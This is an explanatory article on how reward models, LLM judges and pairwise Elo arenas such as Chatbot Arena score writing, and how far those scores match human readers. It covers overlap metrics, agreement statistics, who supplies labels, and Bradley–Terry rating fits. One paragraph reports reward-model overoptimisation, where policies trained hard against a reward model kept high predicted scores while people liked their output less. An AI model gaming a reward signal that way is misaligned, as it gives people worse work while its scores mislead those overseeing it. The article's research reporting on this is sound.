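# Reward models and pairwise Elo arenas as measures of writing quality, and how far their scores track human judgement

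## Why open-ended writing is measured by comparison

Reward models and pairwise arenas are used to measure the quality of text that has no correct answer, such as stories, essays and many chatbot responses. Both rely on pairwise comparison, which means judging which of two texts written for the same prompt is better. An arena collects many of these judgements and publishes a ranking of the language models that wrote the texts. A reward model is a language model trained on such judgements to score a text, or choose between two, without a person. Developers cite arena rankings as evidence of quality and use reward model scores to train new models, so it matters how closely both match what readers would choose.

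A program can check the answer to a sum because there is only one. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) points out that countless valid stories can follow from a single prompt, which leaves nothing to check against. LitBench is a collection of paired stories from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, and one of its prompts reads "Make me cry in two sentences." In one reply, a man lies in bed hoping to wake and find that the woman he has lost is alive, then tells himself that he will see her again only if he never wakes. In the other, the narrator feels arms around the waist, catches a scent from years ago and turns to see a first love who had promised to come back. Reddit's readers gave more upvotes to the first reply, but the second is also a valid answer, since it keeps to two sentences and may well have made somebody cry.

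### Why word overlap fails

For years researchers scored machine-written stories by their resemblance to a story that a person had written for the same prompt. The usual metric was BLEU, which comes from machine translation:

BLEU = BP · exp(w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + w₃ log p₃ + w₄ log p₄)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the text that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the share of two-word sequences, and so on up to p₄ for four-word sequences. The w's are weights, and BP is a penalty for texts shorter than the reference. ROUGE, a family of metrics from summarisation, instead measures how much of the reference appears in the text.

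Neither metric can detect a paraphrase. *OpenMEVA* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "he hired an attorney" and "he employed a lawyer", which have a single-word BLEU of 0.40 because they share only two of five tokens, "he" and the full stop. The two tearful replies share a few common words, such as "had", "been", "find" and "way", but no pair of adjacent words. With either one as the reference, the other would score close to zero, whichever one readers preferred.

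Guan and colleagues call this the one-to-many problem. To measure its effect, they took 1,000 machine-written stories from each of two collections, collected ratings from five readers for each story, and computed the Pearson correlation between the ratings and BLEU (1 means a perfect straight-line relation, 0 means none). The correlations were −0.02 and −0.05. *UNION* (2020), an earlier test on the same collections, had also found weak correlations, of 0.03 and 0.12. On long texts, according to *STORIUM* (2020), ROUGE-L, the variant based on the longest sequence of shared words with gaps allowed, often scores long scattered strings of words like "the" and "of" higher than an unbroken passage.

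*Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (Chhun, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) prints a prompt about an exterminator who must fight every creature he killed, with one human story and two machine stories. The human story gets a perfect BLEU score because it is the reference, but one of its three readers gave it 2 out of 5 each for relevance, coherence and engagement. Both machine stories get 0.01, although readers gave the first 1, 2 and 3 for engagement and the second 3, 2 and 4.

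One result favours overlap metrics. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, and had strong language models write five reference answers to each. BLEU scores against those references agreed with the voter's choice 74.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% for always choosing the longer reply and 77.6% for a large reward model (75.6% in the paper's introduction). Chang and colleagues attribute this to matching facts and formatting. For example, if the prompt asks for the world's population in 2000, good answers all contain "6.1 billion". A sad story has few such details to match. But this explanation is incomplete, because in their breakdown by topic BLEU came closest to the reward models on code and on writing, a category that mixes all kinds of writing requests with role-play. The quality of the references probably matters more.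 When a very small model wrote them, agreement dropped to 60.9%, below the length rule. Overlap therefore works when good answers to the same prompt already exist, which is not the case for most open-ended writing.

### From grades to choices

Instead of comparing texts, people can grade each one. Guan and colleagues collected grades this way but had to add safeguards. They told workers to deduct points for listed faults, partly to counter a tendency to mark high. They also discarded any assignment in which the worker graded the human-written story below 4 or a deliberately spoiled story above 2, which removed about 39% of the assignments for one collection and 75% for the other.

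A grade depends on both the quality of the text and the strictness of the reader. Suppose a strict reader would give the text about the reunion 2 and the text about the bereaved man 3, and a generous reader would give them 4 and 5. Both readers prefer the text about the bereaved man. But if the strict reader grades only that text and the generous reader grades only the other, the reunion text gets the higher grade, 4 to 3. Asking each reader to choose between the two texts removes this problem, because each reader's strictness applies equally to both.

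A choice between two texts does not record how much better the winner was, or whether either text was any good. The number of possible pairs also grows faster than the number of texts. Chhun and colleagues had eleven stories for every prompt, which makes 55 possible pairs, and they used five-point grades because ranking so many systems would have been tedious for the raters. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, instead collected comparisons to train their reward model, and most later work on reward models and arenas has done the same.

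### One prompt through three instruments

Suppose that two chatbots, and not two Reddit users, had written the replies to "Make me cry in two sentences."

In an arena, people judge the replies. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how this works at Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, and the site draws two models and shows their replies side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting that A is better, B is better, they tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so nobody can vote on a model's reputation. It records each result in a table, uses the whole table to compute a strength for each model, and publishes that strength as an Elo-scale rating. A lead of 400 points on this scale means odds of 10 to 1 of winning a comparison.

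A reward model predicts which reply people would prefer, without needing a visitor to vote. In its scalar form, it takes the prompt and one reply and returns a number. With invented figures, it might return 1.3 for the bereaved man and 0.4 for the reunion. Only the gap between the scores is meaningful, because training fits that gap to people's recorded choices. Under the usual formula, a gap of 0.9 means a 71% chance that a person would pick the first reply. A generative reward model takes both replies together and writes out its verdict, which in the simpler of Fein and colleagues' two versions is the single letter A or B.

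An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model given instructions for judging but no special training. Fein and colleagues gave theirs the two stories, labelled A and B, and asked it to reason briefly and then give the letter of the story it chose. In one template, they told the judge to weigh imagery, tension, pattern, energy and insight. In another, they asked which story would get more upvotes on Reddit, which is a slightly different question. Since the verdict can depend on which story comes first, they ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

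### Where the instruments came from

The statistical methods behind these comparisons are much older than language models. In 1952, Bradley and Terry published their model of paired comparisons, in which the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their strengths. The United States Chess Federation adopted Elo's closely related rating system in 1960 (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, *Ranking Unraveled*, 2025).

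Researchers began training reward models for text because they were dissatisfied with ROUGE. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) reports that ROUGE could hardly pick out the summaries people liked, and describes a reward learned from human ratings of 2,500 news summaries. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues used comparisons instead of ratings. They collected about 65,000 choices between summaries, most of them of Reddit posts, trained a scalar reward model on them, and then trained a policy (the text-writing model) to score highly with it. Labellers preferred the policy's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, has since become the dominant one wherever answers cannot be checked.

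Chatbot Arena opened in May 2023 under LMSYS, a collaboration of several universities, and later became a separate project called LMArena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports over 240,000 votes, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) puts the total above 3 million a year later. LLM judges spread in the same period. In MT-Bench, for instance, GPT-4 judged answers to 80 two-turn questions. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains that LLM judges were attractive because they approximate human preferences that would be very expensive to collect.

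### What it means to track human judgement

Papers about all of these instruments claim that the scores "agree with" or "align with" human preferences. This claim can mean three different things, and one can be true of an instrument without the others being true.

The narrowest way for an automatic judge to track human judgement is to pick the same text as people did in a single comparison. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs on which it does so, and a judge that matches the human choice in 8 pairs out of 10 has a pair accuracy of 80%. A coin toss gets 50%, so the useful range runs from 50% to 100%. On LitBench's 2,480 test pairs, the best off-the-shelf LLM judge reached 73% and the best trained reward models 78%. People don't always agree with each other either. Stiennon and colleagues found that two researchers on their own team agreed on 73% of a sample of summary pairs.

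Ranking agreement is about whole models: does the judge put them in the same order as human votes do? Suppose people rank five models A, B, C, D, E and the judge ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Spearman's correlation uses the distance d that each model has moved:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Four models have moved by one place, so Σd² is 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Kendall's correlation counts pairs of models. The judge ranks eight of the ten possible pairs in the human order and reverses two, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The two coefficients describe the same disagreement on different scales, so a Spearman figure from one paper is not comparable with a Kendall figure from another.

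Both coefficients ignore the size of the gaps, which matters when the output is a rating. Let human votes put four models at 1300, 1200, 1100 and 1000 points, and let a judge put them at 1450, 1250, 1050 and 850. The order is identical, so both correlations are a perfect 1. The errors are 150, 50, 50 and 150 points, and their average, the mean absolute error, is 100. In terms of votes, people would choose the top model over the bottom one about 85% of the time, while the judge's ratings imply 97%. (Only differences between ratings carry meaning, so the two scales need a common average before anyone subtracts them.)

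Metrics can usually match human rankings of systems more easily than human scores for single texts, because errors on individual stories partly cancel in a system's average. Chhun and colleagues calculated both kinds of agreement for 72 automatic metrics. When they correlated metric and human scores across the stories for each prompt, then averaged over prompts, most Kendall correlations were below 0.5, and many were below 0.3. When they first averaged each system's scores over all prompts and then correlated them, most were between 0.4 and 0.7. These higher figures are imprecise because the comparison included only ten systems, so each reversed pair changes the coefficient by more than 0.04.

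In the most demanding sense, a score tracks human judgement only if it stays accurate after people use it to select text or train models. Fein and colleagues ran a small test of selection alone. Two GPT models wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, the best reward model ranked them, and crowd-workers compared the top and bottom story for each prompt. The workers chose the top story 56.4% of the time, whereas the model's accuracy on Reddit pairs was 78%. The readers and the kind of text also differed, so selection does not explain the whole drop, but the top and bottom of 64 stories should have been easy to tell apart.

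Training against a reward model can make its scores less reliable. Stiennon and colleagues showed this with summaries rather than stories, but the procedure is the same. They trained a series of policies against one early reward model, letting each move further from its starting point than the last, and asked labellers to compare the results with the reference summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, labellers liked them less while the predicted preference stayed high, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preference, an effect called overoptimisation. ROUGE also became less reliable, though less severely. It agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs from the models trained by imitation, but on only about 50%, no better than chance, of pairs from the better model trained on human feedback. The learned reward models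 still agreed with labellers on 62% of those pairs.

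## The human judgements that serve as the standard

An automatic judge's accuracy is the rate at which it agrees with a particular group of people. The reward models that scored 78% on LitBench agreed with Reddit users' upvotes, while those that scored 62% on summaries agreed with paid labellers. These groups read under different conditions and for different reasons, so the same judge could agree often with one and rarely with the other.

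### Where the labels come from

Some labels come from judgements that people made without a researcher asking for them. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, gathered 317 million such judgements on 2.8 million texts, including forum upvotes, book deals and awards. Arenas and annotation studies instead ask people to compare two texts, which gives the researcher more control but makes the reading less natural.

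Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on replies to their own prompts, so a vote records whether a reply suited the person who asked for it, but not how carefully that person read it. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation to AI developers, argues that voters often spend only a few seconds on a comparison, and so reward confident prose and polished formatting over coherence, which takes longer to check. This is plausible for long stories, but Surge offers no measurements of reading time and has a commercial interest in the argument.

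Forum upvotes come from people who chose to read the story, often in large numbers. But Reddit shows high-scoring replies first, so early upvotes bring more readers, who bring more votes. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, measured the effect of an early vote by giving new posts and comments a single random upvote or downvote and checking their scores four days later, excluding the added vote. One upvote raised a post's final score by 11% on average, and one downvote lowered it by 5%. Among about 96,000 comments, an upvote did not significantly raise the average score, but a downvote cut it by 37%. Stories on r/WritingPrompts are posted as comments under a prompt, so the comment result is more relevant, although the experiment drew its comments from popular threads on any subject.

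Posting time also affects votes, because earlier stories have longer to collect them. Fein and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which the later story had won. When they trained a small reward model without this rule, its accuracy levelled off at 65%. Spangher and colleagues searched more widely for misleading signals, such as the hour of posting or first-person narration, which seems to win votes only because it is common in responses to popular horror prompts. They trained a language model to predict upvotes on r/WritingPrompts and measured its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen successful story above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Correcting for the misleading signals lowered the AUC from 0.79 to about 0.74. Guessing gives 0.5, so about a sixth of the model's apparent skill came from those signals. That estimate depends partly on another language model, which helped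 to decide which signals were misleading.

Paid annotators all answer the same question about the same texts, and the researcher can hide who wrote each text. The main risk is careless work. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared human and machine prose in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They required every reader to justify each choice in two or three sentences, and excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write the justification. Such checks catch people who don't read the texts, but the rest are still paid by the hour to read fiction they didn't choose.

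Professional writers notice faults of craft that other readers miss, but they may also share the conventions of their training. Surge based its leaderboard, Hemingway-bench, on their judgements. Screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and copyeditors from its own platform made over 5,000 blind comparisons between model responses, scoring overall quality and eight narrower qualities such as coherence, creativity and humour. The prompts include emails to landlords and Beat poetry. One user wanted a short story about moving from high school to college in the style of Rita Mae Brown. The losing response had four metaphors in its first five sentences, which the judge called "excessive to the point of parody", and it ended years after college.

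Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 took the top three places in the ranking Surge published with its method, though all three now have successors. Surge doesn't report how many judges it used or how often they agreed, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ranking would change with different professionals. Experts can also supply labels without voting, as with the reward model WQRM, which was trained on professional writers' edits to machine-written passages.

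### What people expect of a model

People who know which model they are using may judge its reputation along with its writing. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 162 paid participants, each using one of six GPT or Claude models. Participants first saw a page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third saw a description of the model they were about to use, a third saw a description of a stronger model, and the rest saw a description of a weaker one. They all then worked with the chatbot to recreate an image, write to an employer about a job and invent funny acronyms.

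Before using the model, participants who expected a stronger one rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 among those who expected a weaker one. This gap narrowed with use but did not close. The quality of the finished work, as graded by GPT-5, depended on the real model and not on how it had been described. Participants' opinions of the model rose or fell according to whether it had met their expectations (standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50 on two questionnaires). The graded quality of their work did not predict these changes (−0.01 and 0.11, neither statistically significant).

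Morabito and colleagues conclude that the preference data behind public leaderboards measure expectations at least as much as the models. This goes beyond their evidence for Chatbot Arena, where voters see the models' names only after voting, a kind of blinding the researchers themselves recommend. Some voters may recognise a model from its style, but the researchers did not test this. Their finding applies more directly to ratings inside a product, where users know what they are using.

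### How far readers agree

To check GPT-5's grades, Morabito and colleagues asked volunteers from their own laboratory to grade 54 submissions for each task, with three raters per task. The mean Spearman correlation between pairs of raters was 0.387 for the images, 0.280 for the messages to the employer and 0.226 for the acronyms. Raters agreed least on the acronyms because these only had to be funny, which depended most on personal taste, whereas the images had a fixed target to match.

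GPT-5's grades correlated with the average of the three raters at 0.575, 0.171 and 0.156 on the same tasks. Across the tasks the mean is 0.301, against 0.298 between people, and Morabito and colleagues infer that the model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. But an average of three raters is easier to match than a single rater, because some of their individual quirks cancel. Suppose a fourth person correlated with each rater at ρ, the same level at which the raters correlated with one another. That person's correlation with the average would be roughly

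√3 · ρ / √(1 + 2ρ)

This comes to 0.50 for the images, 0.39 for the messages and 0.32 for the acronyms. By this measure GPT-5 did slightly better than another person on the images and about half as well on the two writing tasks, although 54 submissions leave a wide margin of error. The result also weakens the finding about expectations, because if the grades for written work were this noisy, they could hardly have predicted anyone's change of opinion, though they were good enough to separate the stronger models from the weaker ones.

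### Experts and lay readers on the same texts

Studies have disagreed on whether people prefer human or machine writing, often with different kinds of reader. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, list two studies in which average readers preferred the machine's writing and two in which literary experts preferred that of professional human writers. The texts also differed, so the list alone cannot show that expertise caused the disagreement.

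Chakrabarty and colleagues had experts and lay readers judge the same pairs of excerpts. The experts were 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing, and the lay readers were 516 college graduates recruited through the site Prolific. Each pair had one excerpt by an MFA writer and one by an AI model, both up to 450 words long and in the style of the same well-known author. Three MFA readers and 19 to 21 lay readers judged each pair without knowing who had written which excerpt. Some judged which excerpt was better written, and others compared both with the author's original passage and judged which was closer in style.

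For 150 of the study's pairs, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the AI text from the same instructions and sample passages as the human writers. For another 90 pairs, the AI text came from GPT-4o fine-tuned on the complete works of the author in question.

| AI text and question | MFA readers choosing AI | Lay readers choosing AI | Agreement among MFA readers (κ) | Agreement among lay readers (κ) |
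|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, style | 29% | 51% | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Prompted, quality | 27% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned, style | 74% | 80% | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 58% | 70% | 0.67 | 0.12 |

The percentages for prompted text are converted from the odds ratios that Chakrabarty and colleagues report, which for quality were 0.13 for MFA readers and 1.82 for lay readers. Each ratio is the odds of choosing an AI excerpt divided by the odds of choosing a human one. When readers must choose one or the other, those two odds are inverses, so the ratio is the square of the odds of choosing the AI excerpt. The square root of 0.13 is 0.36, so MFA readers chose the AI excerpt about 27% of the time. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the experts' preference for human text as six- to eightfold, but in ordinary odds it was less than three to one.

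Even so, MFA readers rated the human writing above prompted AI text for quality, while lay readers preferred the AI text. This seems to be partly because the MFA readers disliked the habits of machine prose. The more confidently a detection program identified an excerpt as AI-written, the less likely they were to choose it, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect. Lay readers were much less sensitive to these signs. Fine-tuning removed most of them. The detector flagged 97% of prompted excerpts but only 3% of fine-tuned ones, and both groups preferred the fine-tuned AI text to the human writing.

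The experts had also written the human excerpts. None judged their own work, but they may have recognised and rewarded the conventions of their own programmes. This cannot fully explain their judgements, since they also preferred the fine-tuned text to their colleagues' work.

Kappa (κ) measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Here a is the share of pairs on which two readers agree and c is the share expected by chance. When both options are equally popular, c is one half, so the lay readers' 0.08 means that two of them agreed on only 54% of pairs. The experts' 0.41 means about 71%, or somewhat more if c takes into account their preference for human text. After fine-tuning, expert agreement rose on quality but fell slightly on style, from 0.58 to 0.54, although Chakrabarty and colleagues write that it increased.

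Spangher and colleagues found another difference between crowds and experts. They had language models score stories on written criteria, such as whether the rhythm holds when read aloud, and tested how much of the predictable preference those scores could explain. The scores explained 57% of it for upvotes on r/WritingPrompts. For experts' best-of lists, they did as well as a model trained on the full text. A judge with a good list of criteria may therefore imitate an editor's preferences better than a forum's.

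### The ceiling that disagreement sets

If readers disagree, no judge can match all of them. To see how high its pair accuracy can go, suppose that on every pair each reader independently shares the majority taste with probability r, which is at least one half. Two readers agree if both side with the majority or both side with the minority:

a = r² + (1 − r)²

Doubling both sides and subtracting 1 gives 2a − 1 = (2r − 1)². The best a judge can do is always to pick the majority's choice, which matches a randomly chosen reader with probability r. Solving for r gives the ceiling:

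best possible pair accuracy = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

If two readers agree on 68% of pairs, 2a − 1 is 0.36, its square root is 0.6 and the ceiling on a judge's agreement with a reader is 80%. A judge could therefore agree with readers 12 points more often than they agree with each other, because it always sides with the majority and individual readers sometimes don't. Morabito and colleagues instead treat agreement between people as the practical limit for an automatic judge.

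The formula assumes that every pair divides readers in the same proportion, which is rarely true. Suppose instead that readers are unanimous on 36% of pairs and split evenly on the other 64%. Two readers still agree on 68% of pairs (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5), but the best possible judge also scores only 68%, because it can do no better than a coin toss on the evenly split pairs. This is the worst case, so with 68% agreement the true ceiling lies between 68% and 80%. Locating it more precisely requires several votes on each pair.

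Chance agreement between Chakrabarty and colleagues' readers is one half, so κ equals 2a − 1, where a is the rate at which two readers agree. On the quality of prompted text, a judge can match a single lay reader at most 64% of the time and a single expert at most about 82% of the time. An accuracy of 64% could therefore be the best possible result against a lay reader but a poor one against an expert.

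These limits apply to matching one person's vote. Combining votes gives a more reliable standard. If each lay reader shared the majority taste 64% of the time, the majority among 19 of them would reflect it about 90% of the time. LitBench's labels also combine many readers' votes, so agreement between two individuals does not limit how accurately a model can predict them. However, upvotes are not independent, and when early votes influence later ones, they provide less information than the same number of independent judgements.

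### Whether minority taste is noise

The ceiling formula counts every disagreement with the majority as a loss, whatever the reason. Spangher and colleagues make a similar choice. They model a preference as the sum of what a program can check, what words can describe, what readers share but cannot describe, and a remainder labelled "noise & personal preference". One reader's settled dislike of ornate prose therefore falls into the same term as another's inattention. This is reasonable for their purpose of studying shared taste. Fein and colleagues also expect tastes to converge, pointing out that MFA programmes assign much the same books and that expert writers agree closely when they rank poetry and prose. But these examples concern experts, and Chakrabarty and colleagues' lay readers agreed only slightly more often than chance.

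Marco and colleagues hold that the variation is meaningful. They describe reader j's opinion of a text x as a weighted sum of the text's measurable features:

U_j(x) = Σ_f w_jf · x_f

Here x_f is a feature such as average sentence length or variation in sentiment, and w_jf is the importance the reader gives it. For each of 101 readers from five collections of stories, they trained a classifier to predict the reader's preferences and extracted the importance of 17 features. The readers fell into two clusters. The mostly lay cluster gave more weight to readability and richness of language, while the mostly expert cluster gave more weight to the development of themes, rhetorical variety and changes in sentiment. However, each collection had its own texts and its own kind of reader, so some of the separation between the clusters may come from differences in the texts.

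An agreement figure cannot show whether readers disagree because their tastes differ or because they make mistakes. If 60% of readers always prefer spare prose and 40% always prefer ornate prose, two readers comparing one text of each kind agree 52% of the time, and a judge that gives everyone the same answer is right for at most 60% of them. Both figures are the same if all readers prefer spare prose but each picks the wrong text by mistake 40% of the time. In the first case, however, a judge given each reader's preference could be right every time, while in the second no judge could be right more than 60% of the time. Telling the cases apart requires repeated choices from the same readers, to see whether their departures from the majority are consistent.

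In Chakrabarty and colleagues' data, at least one minority preference was not noise. When comparing human excerpts with prompted AI text for quality, MFA readers chose the human excerpt almost three times as often. But each pair had 19 lay readers for every three experts, and the AI gets about 53% of the pooled votes. A reward model trained on those votes would learn a slight preference for AI text, not the experts' strong preference against it. Scoring the two groups separately would keep both results, but expert labels are expensive. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid MFA readers $7.50 for each quality comparison, while lay readers earned about $15 an hour.

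## How pairwise votes are turned into ratings

Whoever casts the votes, most arenas turn them into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, trace it to a 1929 paper by Zermelo, whose result Bradley and Terry later rediscovered. On the Elo scale, its formula is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

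Elo gives model A a 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)) chance of beating model B, where R_A and R_B are their ratings. If the ratings are equal, the power of ten is 1 and each model has a 50% chance. If A leads by 400 points, the power of ten is 0.1 and A has a 91% chance, or 10-to-1 odds. Scalar reward models use the same curve in different units, with one unit of reward equal to about 174 Elo points.

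Rearranging the formula gives the gap implied by the votes on a single pair:

R_A − R_B = 400 · log₁₀(A's wins / B's wins)

### Fitting all the votes together

Suppose an arena has three models and collects 100 votes on each pair. A beats B 60–40, B beats C 70–30, and A beats C 75–25.

| Pair | Votes | Gap from this pair alone | Gap in the fit | Win rate in the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60–40 | 70 | 63 | 58.9% |
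| B over C | 70–30 | 147 | 138 | 68.9% |
| A over C | 75–25 | 191 | 201 | 76.1% |

No three ratings can exactly reproduce the gaps calculated from each pair's votes. If A is 70 points above B and B is 147 above C, then A should be 217 above C, but the direct votes between A and C imply a gap of only 191.

The usual solution is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the ratings that make the whole set of votes most probable. For each vote, let y be 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost, and let P be the formula's probability that it would win. The fit maximises this sum over all votes:

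Σ [ y · log P + (1 − y) · log(1 − P) ]

Raising one model's rating changes the sum at a rate proportional to its actual wins minus its predicted wins, so at the maximum the two are equal for every model. A has 135 wins, B has 110 and C has 55. The only rating gaps that reproduce these totals are about 63 points between A and B and 138 between B and C. With these gaps, the formula predicts 58.9 wins for A against B and 76.1 against C, which add up to 135. Each pair's prediction differs from the actual result by about one vote in 100.

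The fit has no finite solution if a model has won all its votes, because a higher rating always makes those votes more probable. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) prevents this by subtracting a small penalty for extreme ratings. The fit also requires a chain of comparisons connecting all the models. If two groups of models have never been compared with each other, the votes contain no information about the distance between the groups' ratings.

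Arenas can also give some votes more weight than others. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), which ranks models by how well they play games, gives each game the same total weight regardless of how many matches it has. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the code behind the site's leaderboards, reweights votes so that models with fewer comparisons are rated fairly.

### Why arenas dropped Elo's method but kept the name

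Elo's system uses the same formula for the chance of winning but processes games one at a time. After each game, it changes A's rating to

R_A + K · (S − P)

S is 1 if A wins, 0.5 for a draw and 0 if A loses. P is A's chance of winning, calculated from the formula before the game, and K sets the size of the step. This method suits chess, where players improve or decline and recent games are the best guide to their current strength.

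However, the ratings depend on the order of the votes. Suppose A and B both start at 1000, K is 32, a common value, and each wins once. If A wins first, A rises to 1016 and B falls to 984. B's win is then a mild upset and earns 17.5 points, so B finishes about 3 points ahead. If B wins first, A finishes ahead. If A won 60 votes in a row and then lost 40 in a row, B would finish about 400 points ahead, even though A had won most of the votes.

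Chatbot Arena used Elo's method when it opened, but Chiang and colleagues found that its ratings varied considerably. They tried different values of K, then computed ratings from 1,000 random orderings of the votes. This made the ratings steadier, but the confidence intervals were too wide. In December 2023 they switched to the Bradley–Terry fit. This suited the arena because, unlike a chess federation, it had every result in one place, and most of its models did not change between votes. *am-ELO* (2025) similarly attributes the ordering errors to the algorithm, not the data.

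The fit treats each model as fixed, so Chiang and colleagues also separated the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, which they had previously counted as one model. The March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, which implies that voters would prefer the older one 57% of the time. Changes in the site's visitors or the competing models between the two periods might have explained the gap, so the team put the March version back online. It continued to perform well across 1,000 new votes.

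The leaderboard column was still called "Arena Elo Rating" after the switch. "Elo" now usually refers to the 400-point scale, not the updating method. *SciArena* (2025), an arena for answers based on scientific literature, also fits a Bradley–Terry model and calls the results Elo ratings.

Daynauth and colleagues compared Elo and Bradley–Terry rankings on about 245,000 Chatbot Arena votes. They looked for sets of three models in which the first beat the second and the second beat the third, then checked whether each method ranked them in that order. Bradley–Terry did so 77% of the time and Elo 68%. The Elo rankings remained unstable even after more than 1,000 reorderings of the votes.

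But Elo was better at predicting votes that the researchers had held back. It scored 0.90, against 0.82 for Bradley–Terry, on a measure of how closely predicted wins matched actual wins. Daynauth and colleagues attribute the gap to the uneven number of votes per model, which ranged from 954 to 30,416, and to Bradley–Terry overrating models that win most of their comparisons. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with how Bradley–Terry is fitted, because each model's predicted total wins match its actual total in the votes used for fitting. On a smaller dataset with evenly distributed comparisons, both methods scored 0.87.

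### Ties

The Bradley–Terry formula allows only wins and losses, but voters often cannot choose. Ameli and colleagues found that 20.4% of 1,374,996 Chatbot Arena comparisons up to September 2024 were ties. Chiang and colleagues count each tie as half a win and half a loss.

The way ties are handled affects the size of the rating gaps. Suppose A wins 48 votes, B wins 32 and 20 are ties. Splitting the ties evenly gives a score of 58–42 and a gap of 56 points. Ignoring them leaves A with 60% of the remaining votes and a gap of 70. Ameli and colleagues also describe two older statistical models that predict ties directly. In Rao and Kupper's model, a voter declares a tie when the difference between the replies falls below a threshold, which gives a gap of 59. Davidson's model makes ties most likely between equally strong competitors and gives a gap of 70.

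Ameli and colleagues found that both versions predicted ties poorly, with errors above 10%, because they used a single threshold for every pair. Letting the threshold vary between pairs cut the error about a hundredfold. The top chatbots kept stable ranks under all the statistical models the researchers compared, while lower-ranked chatbots changed rank more.

When an arena splits ties, the win rate implied by its ratings includes half of them. In the example, A's implied win rate against B would be 58%, although A won outright only 48% of the time.

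### What a gap means

Small gaps correspond to win rates close to 50%:

| Rating gap | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% |
| 18 | 52.6% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

When two models' ratings are close, each point of difference adds about 0.14 percentage points to the leader's expected share of the votes. A model that leads by 18 points would therefore lose about 47 of every 100 votes against its rival, counting each tie as half a loss.

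Only the gaps between ratings are meaningful, so the scale has no fixed zero, and a rating of 1200 can be interpreted only by comparing it with others in the same table. Chatbot Arena set its scale by fixing one model, Mixtral-8x7B, at 1114. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* centres its ratings on 1500, and *Schedule, Rank, Profile* sets its weakest model to 0.

Ratings from two arenas would not be comparable even if both scales had the same zero, because the size of the gap between two models also depends on the voters. Suppose careful readers prefer model A to model B 75% of the time, a gap of 191 points. In another arena with the same texts, a third of the voters choose at random, so A's share falls to 67% and the gap to 120 points. Voters with different tastes can even reverse the order. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' quality comparisons, the MFA readers' choices would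 put human writing about 175 points above prompted AI text, while the lay readers' choices would put it about 50 points below.

### Confidence intervals

A different sample of votes would have produced slightly different ratings. Many arenas estimate this variation with the bootstrap. They draw a new set of votes at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and fit the ratings again. After many repetitions (100 for *SciArena*, 500 for *Schedule, Rank, Profile*), the middle 95% of a model's ratings form its confidence interval. LMArena now calculates its intervals with a formula instead, which is faster.

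With only 100 votes, the estimated rating gap between two models is imprecise. If A beats B 60–40, the 95% interval for A's true share of votes runs from about 50% to 70%, which corresponds to a gap of anywhere from 3 to 144 points. Distinguishing two models 18 points apart would take about 1,400 votes between them, though votes comparing either one with other models also help.

LMArena's announcement of its code includes a top ten computed from a public set of about 140,000 votes. The models in fourth and ninth place are 12 points apart, which means the higher-rated one is expected to win 51.8% of the time. The confidence intervals of all six models from fourth to ninth place overlap.

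Chatbot Arena has also published ranks that account for the intervals. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe the rule in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Under this rule, five models in LMArena's example would share second place.

The bootstrap intervals account only for sampling error. Huang and colleagues point out that the bootstrap treats votes as independent draws from one population, but the same people may vote repeatedly. The intervals can therefore understate the real uncertainty.

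### Cycles

A single scale cannot represent a cycle. If A beats B 60–40, B beats C 60–40 and C beats A 60–40, each model has 100 wins and 100 losses. The fit therefore gives all three the same rating and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, as it would if readers had no preference.

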